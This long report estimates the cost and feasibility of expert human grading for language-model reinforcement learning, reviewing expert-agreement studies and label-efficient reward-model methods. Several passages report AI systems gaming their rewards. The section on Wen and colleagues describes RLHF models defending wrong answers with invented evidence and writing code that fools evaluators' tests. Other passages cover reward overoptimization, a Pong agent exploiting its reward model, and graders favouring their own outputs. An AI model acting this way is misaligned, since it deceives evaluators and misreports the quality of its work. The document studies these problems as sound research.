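Training steps happen in sequence, and a step could not end until its reviews were finished. R1-Zero had only 512 rollouts to grade in each step, so at most 512 of the 30,000 experts could work at once. Even if every review took exactly 109 minutes and experts were available day and night, 10,400 steps would take 18,900 hours, or about 26 months, compared with just over eight days for the original run.

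Hiring more people does not help, because a single review is hard to divide. Sixty people reading a legal memo for one minute each would not produce the verdict of one person who read it for an hour. Proofs are also hard to divide, even though they come in steps. Pandit and colleagues counted a step as incorrect if it relied on an earlier mistake, so whoever judges the ninth step has to know whether the fourth was sound.

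Larger batches reduce the total wait. If R1-Zero had generated 8,192 outputs at a time, as DeepSeek's companion run did, experts could have graded each batch in parallel, and the wait across all 650 batches would have been 49 days.

Xiaomi's design suits human graders even better because it has only 30 steps, each with 25,088 rollouts. A workforce of 30,000 could grade a whole step with each person grading at most one rollout. The wait for those grades would depend on how many hours the graders work.

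- If all 30,000 were at their desks when the rollouts arrived, the step would take 109 minutes to grade, and 30 steps would take a little over two days.
- If they worked full time in shifts spread over the whole week, a step would take 6.4 hours on average. The run would last about eight days, compared with just under six in reality.
- If they worked only the hours that Mercor's payroll implies at $90 an hour, about 44,000 hours a day in total, each step would take a little over a day and the run would take a month.

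In theory, then, graders working in parallel could nearly keep up with a run like Xiaomi's, but the calculation treats all 30,000 as interchangeable. Gonzalez and colleagues gave evaluators only problems in fields where they had published, and OpenAI matched its graders to tasks by occupation. If the 30,000 were spread evenly over 44 occupations, each occupation would have about 680 people. Grading one step made up entirely of legal memos would take 680 lawyers more than eight working days, and 30 such steps would take them about a year.

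Scores are more consistent when one expert grades all sixteen rollouts in a group, because graders differ in strictness, but this is slower. If each rollout after the first takes ten minutes, which is optimistic, the group takes 4.3 hours. That is still within the average length of a Xiaomi step, but it would extend R1-Zero's 26 months of waiting to more than five years.

At the rental price DeepSeek assumed, 18,900 hours of waiting would have added about $19 million to the cost of R1-Zero, and the hardware would have been in use about 1% of the time. For Pro, a pause costs at least $18,200 an hour, or about $1 million if training pauses for 109 minutes at each of the 30 steps. In both cases the idle hardware costs much less than the experts do.

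### What a rich laboratory could buy

A laboratory with enough money could pay some of these bills. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of AI models. Those developers therefore spent roughly $560 million with a single supplier in six months, which is more than the $458 million calculated for R1-Zero and more than eight times the $65 million for a run of Xiaomi's size.

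The real price would be higher than those two figures because Mercor passes on only about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. A client therefore pays about $135 for an hour of work that earns the expert $90. At that price, a run of Xiaomi's size would cost $185 million and R1-Zero $1.3 billion. The largest companies could still afford either, but they would probably have little reason to pay 70 times Pro's computing cost for experts to read code that a test can check.

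A more sensible plan would reserve experts for the tasks that need them. For the roughly 98,000 aesthetic design rollouts in one of Xiaomi's runs, first reviews would cost $8.4 million at median wages, or about $24 million at $135 an hour. The designs could well be quicker to judge than the average professional task. This plan is feasible, and its cost is not out of proportion to what leading developers already spend on experts.

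As runs get longer, the shortage of expert graders becomes harder to solve with money. A 5,000-step run at Xiaomi's batch size produces 125 million rollouts. Grading them at $86 each would cost $10.8 billion and take 228 million hours. Mercor's 30,000 contractors would need more than three and a half years to do it, working full-time and for no other client. Higher wages would at first mostly draw experts away from other projects. The supply of qualified people grows slowly. OpenAI, for example, accepted fewer than 10% of those who applied to write its tasks. Foody told Advisor Perspectives that Mercor plans to expand its contractor base "by many orders of magnitude", and only growth on that scale would make it feasible to grade such a run directly.

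Even a company that could afford all this grading would have to weigh it against other uses of the same experts, such as writing scoring guides. Some Mercor contractors write these guides, which developers use both to train models and to evaluate their answers. A scoring guide applies to every attempt at a question, whereas a grade applies to only one. DeepSeek's pool contained 80,000 reasoning questions, so R1-Zero made about 67 attempts at each if it drew on them evenly. If an expert could write the criteria for a question in 109 minutes, the time a first review takes, covering all 80,000 would cost $6.9 million at the same wages, compared with $458 million for grading every attempt. A model would then have to apply the criteria 5.3 million times, and experts would not see most of the results.

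## Studies of how far experts agree

The cost estimates so far assume that one expert's grade is enough. If a second expert would often give a different grade, a developer has to buy more grades to get the same information. Several research teams have had two or more qualified people judge the same work. Agreement ranged from 71% when the judges chose the better of two professional documents to 99.8% when they judged single facts within a document.

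### Comparing finished work

In OpenAI's GDPval study, experts compared a model's work with a professional's version of the same task. A verdict counts as 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. If two experts give verdicts H₁ and H₂, their agreement is

1 − |H₁ − H₂|.

Patwardhan and colleagues measured agreement between pairs of experts who had graded the same work. A pair scored 1 for identical verdicts, 0 for opposite verdicts, and 0.5 if one expert picked a winner and the other called a tie. The average was 70.8%. Two people who picked the winner by tossing coins would average 50%, so the experts were less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. OpenAI also asked other experts to review tasks on which its model GPT-5 had lost, and in about 23% of these ratings, the new expert preferred the model's version.

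OpenAI's automated grader, which is based on GPT-5, agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time. Both this rate and the 71% rate at which experts agreed with each other were highest for weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. This suggests that experts will agree less as the policy improves during training. The sixteen rollouts in a group also come from the same policy, so they are probably closer in quality than a model's work and a professional's, and experts might well agree on them less than 71% of the time.

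### Judging one criterion at a time

Experts can also judge whether a piece of work meets a stated criterion. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how models answer health questions, includes 34 general criteria, such as whether the answer asks for missing context or refers an emergency properly. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) re-analyzed 60,896 yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians. Most answers had two graders per criterion, and the graders disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

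Agreement of about 78% is less impressive than it sounds, because the physicians said "met" 77% of the time and would often have agreed by luck. Take 100 judgments at roughly these rates. Two physicians each say "met" 77 times. Both say "met" on 66 items, both say "not met" on 12, and they differ on 22. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

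Two physicians who each marked 77% of the items "met" at random would be expected to agree on 0.77² + 0.23² = 64.6% of them. Kappa is therefore (0.78 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) = 0.38, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Other studies report macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for each verdict so that the more common verdict doesn't dominate the result. A verdict's F1 is twice the number of items on which both graders gave it, divided by the total number of times the two graders gave it. In the example, F1 is 2 × 66 / (77 + 77) = 0.86 for "met" and 2 × 12 / (23 + 23) = 0.52 for "not met", so macro F1 is 0.69.

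In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) calculated macro F1 for the real judgments. The physicians scored 0.672 against colleagues who had judged the same answers, and Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, scored 0.698 against the physicians.

Differences in how strictly physicians grade explain little of their disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variance in verdicts to which physician gave them, which is about 4% of the variance between physicians judging the same case. Excluding seven outliers' votes lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Having one expert grade a whole group, which keeps strictness constant, would therefore have removed little of the noise in this data.

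When a conversation lacked necessary context or was ambiguously phrased, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as in conversations without uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. These categories of uncertainty explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas's best model for predicting disagreement from the text would rank a disputed case above an undisputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so a developer could not use it to decide which rollouts need a second opinion.

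Experts can also disagree when the criteria are written for a particular case. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo et al., 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations and their criteria to Japan's health system. Two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 judgments, with a kappa of 0.51. Their raw agreement was slightly lower than in HealthBench, but their kappa was higher because their verdicts were more evenly split, which made chance agreement less likely.

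### Where experts agree almost perfectly

The highest agreement comes from *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), which reports a Google DeepMind test of professional work with blueprints, charts, medical scans and similar files. Three experts graded one piece of model work for each of 50 tasks, criterion by criterion. Pairs of experts gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time. An automated grader agreed with the experts 96.2% of the time, for a kappa of 0.91.

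Singh and colleagues say they expected this, because the criteria are objective and factual. Each one states what the grader should find, such as a required field or a computed value and its tolerance. The team included only criteria with the three highest of five weights, so the result may not apply to minor points of formatting.

These studies differ in profession, metric and sampling, and any of those could affect the rates. A Chinese medical benchmark gives a cleaner comparison, because the same physicians answered different kinds of questions about the same responses. For Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, three physicians each made 1,296 yes-or-no judgments about a model's responses to 159 cases built from laboratory reports. The average macro F1 of a physician, measured against a reference based on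 the other two, depended on what the criterion asked about:

- 0.962 for clinical calculations
- 0.930 for critical errors
- 0.873 for identifying the relevant clinical information
- 0.871 for matching the case to the right evidence
- 0.809 for clinical recommendations
- 0.801 for applying the evidence to the patient

Graders therefore agree most when they only have to check a fact, and less when they have to decide what would be appropriate for a particular patient, even if they only answer yes or no.

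Experts can also disagree when the question is narrowed to a single quality. On a platform where clinicians compare pairs of answers, Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues selected 576 pairs for which every clinician had picked the same overall verdict. On which answer was safer, the clinicians' kappa was only 0.31, compared with 0.51 for clinical soundness. Judging safety still requires estimating what could go wrong.

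| Study | What experts judged | Agreement between experts | Automated grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which of two finished pieces of work is better | 70.8%, with ties counting half | 65.7% |
| Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues, using HealthBench | Whether a health answer meets a general criterion | Macro F1 0.672 | Macro F1 0.698 |
| Hisada and colleagues | Whether a health answer meets a criterion for that case | 75.6%; kappa 0.51 | Kappa 0.70 against verdicts settled by review |
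| Zhao and colleagues | Whether a response to a laboratory report meets a criterion for that case | Macro F1 0.904 | Macro F1 0.930 |
| Singh and colleagues | Whether a file contains a stated fact or feature | 99.8% | 96.2%; kappa 0.91 |

### What a list of facts leaves out

A developer could try to turn every task into a list of facts, but this moves the expert's work to an earlier stage. For each MKA task, an expert spent three to eight hours collecting the files, solving the task and writing an average of 71 criteria.

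A list of criteria can be easy to apply but describe good work poorly. In *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), physicians at leading Chinese hospitals answered 285 medical cases, and other physicians graded the answers against 30 criteria per case. The average answer met 10.2 of the 30, or 34%. Some of the answers may have been weak, since 80 of the 135 physicians who wrote or scored them were residents. Many criteria also probably describe things that a competent physician would leave unsaid. Frontier models met 40% to 52% of the criteria on the full benchmark, although a stricter, automated grader scored them.

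If a reward counts the criteria that an answer meets, the policy can raise it by mentioning more things. Zhao and colleagues asked two models for concise, default and detailed responses to the same cases, and both models' scores rose with length. A physician comparing whole responses might prefer the short one because it puts the urgent advice where the patient will see it, but the reward won't reflect that unless someone has written a criterion for it.

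A list also misses faults that its author did not foresee. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a bathroom design task in which GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, while the actual 3D model was untextured and malformed. The work would have met a criterion requiring a realistic picture of the room. A client who opened both files would have noticed the problem, but looking for any possible fault takes more time and expertise than checking a list.

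### What disagreement costs

A simple model shows how disagreement raises the number of labels that training needs. Suppose every yes-or-no question has a right answer. Each expert gets it wrong with probability e, whichever answer is right, and one expert's mistake does not make another's more likely. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

a = (1 − e)² + e², which gives 2a − 1 = (1 − 2e)².

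Errors reduce the average difference between the scores of good and bad work by a factor of 1 − 2e, because each wrong verdict cancels a right one. The random variation in the scores stays about the same. The number of labels needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so the developer needs

1 / (1 − 2e)² = 1 / (2a − 1)

times as many labels as with perfect graders. At an agreement rate of 71%, each expert is wrong about 18% of the time and the multiplier is 2.4. It is about 2 at the Japanese physicians' 75.6%, almost exactly 1 at 99.8%, and 5 at 60%. At 50%, the labels contain no information and no number of them is enough.

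Collecting 2.4 times as many labels would raise the estimated cost of grading DeepSeek-R1-Zero from $458 million to about $1.1 billion, and the estimated cost for the design tasks in one of Xiaomi's runs from $8.4 million to about $20 million.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts in a group are good and the grader errs 18% of the time. On average, the grader passes 3.3 of the good attempts and 2.1 of the 12 bad ones, so nearly two in five of the attempts that training reinforces are bad. The average advantage of a good attempt falls from +1.73 to about +1.0.

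Asking three experts to grade each rollout and taking the majority verdict raises accuracy from 82% to 92%. The run then needs 1.4 times as many rollouts as it would with perfect graders, but 4.3 times as many labels, because each rollout needs three. When labels are the main expense, it is cheaper to grade more rollouts once each.

The same model explains how an automated grader can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. When two experts agree 71% of the time, a perfect grader would agree with either one 82% of the time, because only the expert would make errors. In the Japanese study, the research team settled the final verdicts after reviewing the physicians' disagreements. All nine automated graders agreed with those verdicts better than the two physicians agreed with each other. The grader that Hisada and colleagues chose for their main results had a kappa of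 0.70 with the final verdicts. The physicians had a kappa of 0.51 with each other, which implies about √0.51 = 0.71 for each of them against the truth if their errors were independent. On that assumption, the grader was about as accurate as one physician.

Real grading departs from these assumptions in several ways.

- **Ties.** The formula assumes two possible verdicts, and OpenAI's experts had three, so the multiplier of 2.4 is approximate.
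- **Borderline work.** Borgohain and Mariathas find that physicians agree about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on the ones in between, although part of this pattern follows from using the same votes to measure quality and disagreement. If most errors concern work of nearly equal quality, each one does less harm and the multiplier is too high.
- **Lopsided errors.** The automated grader in MKA passed 7.1% of what the experts failed, but failed only 2.1% of what they passed. If just one attempt in a hundred is good, a grader with these rates passes about seven bad attempts along with it.
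- **Disputed standards.** Experts with different values may disagree without either being wrong, in which case there is no single truth for their votes to converge on.
- **Shared mistakes.** If experts tend to make the same errors, they agree more often than their accuracy justifies, and the multiplier is too low.

### Errors that averaging does not remove

Collecting more verdicts averages out independent errors, but not errors that all graders share. If every expert in a field would wrongly approve the same 10% of outputs, a thousand verdicts on each output would not correct those approvals. The experts would also agree perfectly about those outputs, so their shared error would look like reliability in an agreement study.

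The criteria themselves can be wrong. One HealthBench conversation about chest pain came from Brazil, and a criterion worth 9 points required the answer to give Brazilian emergency numbers. When Hisada and colleagues translated it into Japanese without changing the numbers, none of 54 model responses met the criterion. After they substituted Japan's 119, 48 did. Careful graders applying the translated criterion would have agreed with one another while marking down correct advice. The team also found errors in the original criteria, including one that deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions.

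Training can make shared errors more common. Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which rewards are based on human judgments. The models answered questions about long passages of text and attempted programming problems, all with known answers, and people had three to ten minutes to decide whether an output was correct. After training, the models were better at convincing these evaluators but no better at the tasks. The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programming problems.

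The trained models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. In programming, they wrote incorrect code that passed the tests the evaluators thought of. No one had instructed them to mislead. The reward favored answers that looked correct, and on hard questions these were easier to produce than correct answers.

The experiment does not show how quickly a specialist with an hour per output would be fooled. More time would probably reduce the effect, but a large training run does not have enough expert time. The outputs had become harder to judge, which does not mean that people's abilities had declined. An agreement rate measured before training may therefore be out of date by the end. It would not necessarily fall, because evaluators who all find the same false argument convincing will agree with each other.

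### Graders that prefer their own work

Automated graders also have shared errors, which the agreement rates in the table can hide. OpenAI's original grader for HealthBench, GPT-4.1, had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians, close to Gemma-4-31B's 0.698. Yet on the hardest 1,000 conversations, gpt-oss-120b scored 22.8% when GPT-4.1 graded it and 34.4% when Gemma did. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues conclude that the difference comes from the graders. The agreement tests covered only the 34 general criteria, but most of the score on these conversations depends on criteria written for each case, and Gemma is more lenient on those.

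Models also tend to favor their own outputs. The GPT-5 grader in GDPval agreed less with the human experts when it judged work from OpenAI's more capable models. Singh and colleagues used an OpenAI model as their grader and saw no sign of favoritism, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came last of the four models tested. This is weak evidence, since the grader could have favored Astra and still ranked it last.

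The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and research planning. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the leading models scored 65% on average by the standards Epoch applies to human work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) extended the test. Epoch graded the work by hand, and none of the six models met its standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

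If most of the comparisons in a study are easy, a grader can have a high average rate of agreement with experts and still be wrong whenever a person's work is better than its own. The Center for AI Safety, which runs a test based on real freelance projects, built an automated judge that opens and inspects the files as a client would, but the Center still considers human judges necessary.

Part of this bias cancels out in reinforcement learning, because raising the score of every rollout in a group by the same amount leaves their advantages unchanged. The remaining problem is a weakness the grader and the policy share. If neither can detect that a first attempt needed more work, a rollout that stops there loses no reward, and training does not correct the policy.

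## Experiments on training with few expert labels

A developer who can afford thousands of expert labels, but not millions, can use them to build a grader and have it score the rollouts, in a repeating loop.

1. Experts judge a sample of the policy's outputs.
2. The developer fits a reward model to their labels, or works the experts' comments into the instructions for a prompted judge.
3. The grader scores every rollout, and the policy trains on its scores.
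4. Once the policy's outputs differ a good deal from those the experts saw, the developer collects fresh labels and goes back to step 2.

How much expert labeling a grader saves depends on how many rollouts it can score per label before its scores diverge from the experts'. Researchers have measured this on computer games, simulated robots, chat responses, short stories and research plans.

### From key presses to reward models

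Some early systems used people's feedback directly as the reward in a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, mention two: Cobot, a software agent in the online world LambdaMOO, and an agent in a virtual kitchen.

Knox and Stone's own system, TAMER, chose actions using a model of a human trainer's feedback. The trainer watched the agent on a screen and pressed one key to approve of what it did and another to disapprove. The model learned to predict the trainer's response to each possible action, and the agent took the action with the best prediction. When the trainer pressed nothing, the agent kept using the predictions it already had.

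Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris. By the third game it cleared an average of 66 lines, while one earlier learning program had needed 120 games to reach 50. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve its play any further. Programs that learned from the game's own score became much better players, but slowly. The best of them learned nothing in its first 500 games and cleared 586,103 lines per game after 3,000, which is far more games than a human trainer would sit through.

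In a second task, a simulated car had to rock back and forth between two hills to gain momentum. It acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for a person to judge each action, so TAMER spread the credit for a key press over the actions of the previous 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. Even in these simple tasks, the trainers' reaction time and patience limited how much reward they could give.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, called direct human reward "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and used the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a reward model to their choices. Contractors took three to five seconds per choice. With 700 choices per task, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated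 robotics tasks. With 5,500 choices per game on seven Atari games, it matched or beat the true reward on some and fell well short on others. About 900 choices, made in less than an hour, taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a skill whose reward is hard to write by hand.

People labeled less than 1% of what the agents did. Christiano and colleagues estimate that the reward model cut the human feedback needed by a factor of roughly 1,000. In a driving game, 1,300 human choices were enough to train an agent over 4 million frames. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 labels cost about $36, compared with $25 for the computing in an Atari run. At $86 each, the estimated price of a first professional review, the same number of labels would cost $430,000.

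Collecting all the labels at the start did not work. The reward model then captured only part of the goal, and the agents exploited what it missed. In Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless identical volleys.

### Collecting labels during training

Developers of language models have mostly collected their labels once, from a fixed policy. Li and Yan (2025) say in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that this makes inefficient use of expensive human feedback. Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured the effect on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with 200,000 varied prompts. Instead of a human rater, they used a larger reward model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scored two responses and chose between them at random using the Bradley–Terry probability.

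In the conventional version, the starting policy wrote all the pairs and the simulated rater chose between the responses in each pair before training began. In the online version, the software processed the prompts in batches of 64. The policy wrote sixteen responses to each prompt, and the simulated rater chose between two of them. The software updated the reward model with these 64 choices. It then used the reward model to score all the responses, plus sixteen responses to each of 64 new, unlabeled prompts, which made 32 scored responses per choice.

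The best online version, which also selected the pairs to compare, needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the conventional version at 200,000. Asghari and colleagues also project a much larger gain. They fitted a curve to each method's win rate against the starting policy,

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b),

where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted constants. Extended far enough, the curves imply that a million labels would do the work of a billion. The tenfold gain is a measurement. The thousandfold gain is an extrapolation that stretches the conventional method's curve to 5,000 times as many labels as the experiment used.

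Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then collapse. The reinforcement signal for a response was p − ½, where p is the reward model's probability that the response beats the one it is paired with. Adding a small positive constant to this signal prevented the collapse. If the constant were 0.02, a response with a 49% chance of winning would get +0.01 instead of −0.01, so training would make only clearly worse responses less likely.

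Two features of the test probably make the method look better than it is. The same simulated rater supplied the labels and determined the final win rates, so the experiment does not show whether a different judge would have found the same improvement. The rater's choices also followed exactly the formula that the reward model assumes, whereas human raters make other kinds of mistakes as well.

### Choosing which pairs to label

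Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs, and the rater sees only one of them. To choose that pair, Asghari and colleagues attached 100 small networks to the reward model, each starting from different random weights. Each network predicts how likely the rater is to prefer the first response in a pair. The predictions tend to be similar when earlier labels make the preference clear and to differ when they don't, so the software selects the pair whose predictions have the highest variance.

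Suppose half the networks give the first response a 90% chance of being chosen and the other half give it 10%. The variance is 0.16, and the rater's choice will show which half was closer. If all 100 networks give it 50%, the variance is zero, and the method skips that pair because one more choice would add little information. For a prompt that asked whether a comment's sentiment was positive or negative, the lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", which requires the rater to choose between two different sentiments.

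Other tests of selection have had mixed results. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, report comparable or better results with as little as a sixth of the labels. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found almost no benefit over choosing pairs at random, although selection made each training cycle take about 20 times as long. Earlier, Christiano and colleagues picked clips on which the predictions of several reward models differed, and on some tasks this did worse than picking at random.

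Differences in the tests may explain part of the conflict. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, on models of up to 7 billion parameters with AI judges. Their rule favors pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, whereas Asghari and colleagues look for pairs whose outcome is uncertain. But Melikidze and colleagues also favor large gaps, and they report savings compared with static ways of building a dataset. Oh and colleagues compared their rule with random draws from the current policy's outputs, which is probably a stronger baseline.

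The extra computing time matters less when experts supply the labels. An AI judge's labels cost so little that a twentyfold slowdown to save some of them is hard to justify. At $86 per expert label, selection that cut a budget of 7,500 labels by only 10% would save about $64,000.

### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the choices to update the policy itself. It starts from the usual goal of a high reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The policy that best meets this goal has a known formula:

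π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z,

where π(y) is the probability that the policy gives response y, π_ref(y) is the starting model's probability, r(y) is the reward, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels. The policy's own probabilities then predict which response a person will prefer, and training adjusts them until the predictions fit the recorded choices. With β = 0.1, if the policy has doubled the probability of one response and halved that of another, it predicts a 53.5% chance that the person prefers the first.

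In this method an expert's choice updates the policy with no grader in between, so in that sense experts can train a language model directly. But each choice affects training only through the two responses the expert compared, and the rest of the rollouts are not scored. When Asghari and colleagues updated their policy without a reward model, their best result improved on the conventional method but was not competitive with the online version that used a reward model.

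An expert can also choose only between responses that the policy writes. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, construct a case with two possible answers in which the starting model rarely gives the better one. They prove that DPO, even with fresh pairs from the current policy, can remain well short of the best policy for up to ½ × exp(1 / (8β)) rounds of one comparison each. That is about 260 comparisons at β = 0.02 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01. To address this, they add a bonus that steers the policy toward responses it would otherwise seldom try. Li and Yan show that such bonuses can still waste labels, for example by comparing two unfamiliar answers when the useful comparison is between an unfamiliar answer and a good familiar one. These are worst cases in simplified settings, but they suggest that random pairs are enough when good answers already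 appear regularly among the policy's outputs.

### A strong model in the expert's place

Ye and Benton compared expert reward on every rollout with several schemes that used fewer expert labels, using a strong model as the expert. In one task, the small open model Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word stories and Claude Opus 4.1 judged them. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for a first experiment on a research proposal and Claude Opus 4.5 judged them. The judge wrote a detailed critique of each output before scoring it from 0 to 100.

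Training directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 labels and raised the average expert score by 39 points for stories and 18 points for plans. Ye and Benton stopped there because further training made the outputs all alike, and they counted these gains as 100%.

At the other extreme, the policy's own base model did the grading, with the same instructions as the expert. The expert score rose at first, then fell within a few hundred steps while the grader's score kept climbing, a pattern called overoptimization. Stopping at the best point recovered 8% of the gain for stories and 39% for plans.

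Better instructions for the weaker grader helped only with the stories. The strong model read ten outputs with the expert's critiques and wrote a scoring guide for the grader. The software tested 10 or 20 such guides on 800 to 960 labeled outputs and averaged the scores from the best ones. Most of the labels went into choosing between guides and checking for overoptimization. For stories, this method recovered up to 35% of the gain with about 3,000 labels, a fiftieth of the number used in direct training. For plans, it recovered about 35% with a thirtieth of the labels, which was no better than the grader had done without a guide. Rewriting the guides later in training added little in either task.

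Separate guides for each prompt helped even less, with almost no gain for stories and none for plans. This is only weak evidence against paying experts to write a scoring guide for each question instead of grading the attempts, because each guide drew on just two to six graded outputs and a stronger grader might have applied the guides better.

Fine-tuning the grader to reproduce the expert's written judgments worked much better. For stories, 20,000 labels at the start and 10,000 more after every 800 steps recovered the whole gain with a third of the labels that direct training needed. Starting with 3,000 labels and adding 1,500 every 500 steps recovered about 80% of the gain with as little as a twentieth of the labels. At 64 rollouts per step, that meant 1,500 new labels for every 32,000 rollouts. For plans, a similar label budget recovered the whole gain with a tenth of the labels that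 direct training needed.

In the story task, fine-tuning the grader on a small number of judgments made it agree less with the expert than it had before any fine-tuning, and it took thousands of judgments to reverse this. The developer also could not have bought all the labels at the start, because the trained policy, like the Pong agent, produced kinds of output that the first labels did not cover. When Ye and Benton trained the story policy again from scratch, the graders from the second and third rounds recovered the full gain, but a grader trained only on judgments of the starting policy's outputs did not.

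Each method had only one or two runs, and results varied noticeably between runs that differed only in random seed. The gaps between fine-tuned and prompted graders are much larger than that variation, but the difference between 35% and 39% is not.

### Written reasons and bare scores

An expert who scores a research plan has usually worked out what is wrong with it, and training a reward model on scores alone discards that information. Ye and Benton trained a grader for the story task on only the expert's scores, using as many labels as their largest budget allowed. The policy overoptimized against this grader within 200 steps in every round. Each new batch of labels brought the grader's scores back into line with the expert's, but they diverged again within a few hundred steps. Graders trained on the expert's full written judgments stayed in line with the expert much longer, even with a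 fraction of the labels.

A third kind of grader, trained on the critiques without the scores, did as well as the one trained on both, so the critique was the useful part of the label. An expert could say what works in a story and what doesn't without deciding whether it deserves 62 or 68.

However, the comparison with the score-only grader is flawed because that grader output a number immediately, while the others wrote an assessment first. Part of their advantage may come from reasoning before scoring rather than from what the expert wrote.

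*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the two, using critiques written by people. All its graders wrote an assessment of two responses before picking the better one. With only two possible verdicts, a grader can often be right by luck or for a bad reason. When the graders picked the response that people had preferred, Gemini 2.5 Pro's critique was flawed 26% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 34% of the time. Wang and colleagues therefore trained graders with a bonus for making the same main points as the human critic. These graders outperformed otherwise identical graders rewarded only for correct verdicts.

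To need fewer human critiques, they also trained a second model to predict the bonus, using the examples that had critiques, and then used its predictions for examples that had only verdicts. The results were comparable to those with human critiques for every example.

Written reasons need not add much to the bill, because the $86 estimate already includes the time that OpenAI's graders spent justifying their verdicts.

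*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) uses written feedback instead of numerical rewards. It trains a policy to write the kind of response that would receive a given piece of feedback. The policy then writes responses conditioned on positive feedback, those responses receive new feedback, and the cycle repeats.

### What these label budgets would cost

Ye and Benton report how many times fewer labels their method needs than direct training. For stories, they used 3,000 labels and report a fiftyfold saving, which implies that direct training used about 150,000. The table's figure for direct training on plans, 100,000 labels, is an assumption.

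| Task and method | Share of the gain | Expert labels | Cost at $86 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, expert scores every rollout | 100% | about 150,000 | $12.9 million |
| Stories, fine-tuned grader, largest budget | 100% | about 50,000 | $4.3 million |
| Stories, fine-tuned grader, smallest budget | about 80% | about 7,500 | $645,000 |
| Stories, grader with scoring guide | up to 35% | about 3,000 | $258,000 |
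| Plans, expert scores every rollout | 100% | about 100,000 | $8.6 million |
| Plans, fine-tuned grader | 100% | about 10,000 | $860,000 |
| Plans, grader with scoring guide | about 35% | about 3,300 | $284,000 |
| Chat responses, labels collected once | – | 200,000 | $17.2 million |
| Chat responses, labels collected online | same win rate | under 20,000 | under $1.7 million |

Reviewing a 1,000-word story or plan probably takes less than the 109 minutes of an average professional review, so the real costs for these two tasks would be lower. The prices are a better guide to what similar numbers of labels would cost for legal memos or engineering reports.

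The schedule is manageable too. At 109 minutes per label, 100 experts would each spend about 55 hours on the first 3,000 labels of the smallest story budget and about 27 hours on every later batch of 1,500. Each expert would need three and a half weeks of full-time work to complete the whole budget, and training would be paused for most of that time.

Using a tenth to a twentieth as many labels would cut the cost of expert grading for a run the size of Xiaomi's from $65 million to between $3.2 million and $6.5 million, which still exceeds Pro's whole computing bill. Grading the design tasks alone would cost $420,000 to $840,000. A run of 125 million rollouts would still cost over $500 million to grade with a twentieth of the labels, so in the longest runs each label would have to cover many more rollouts.

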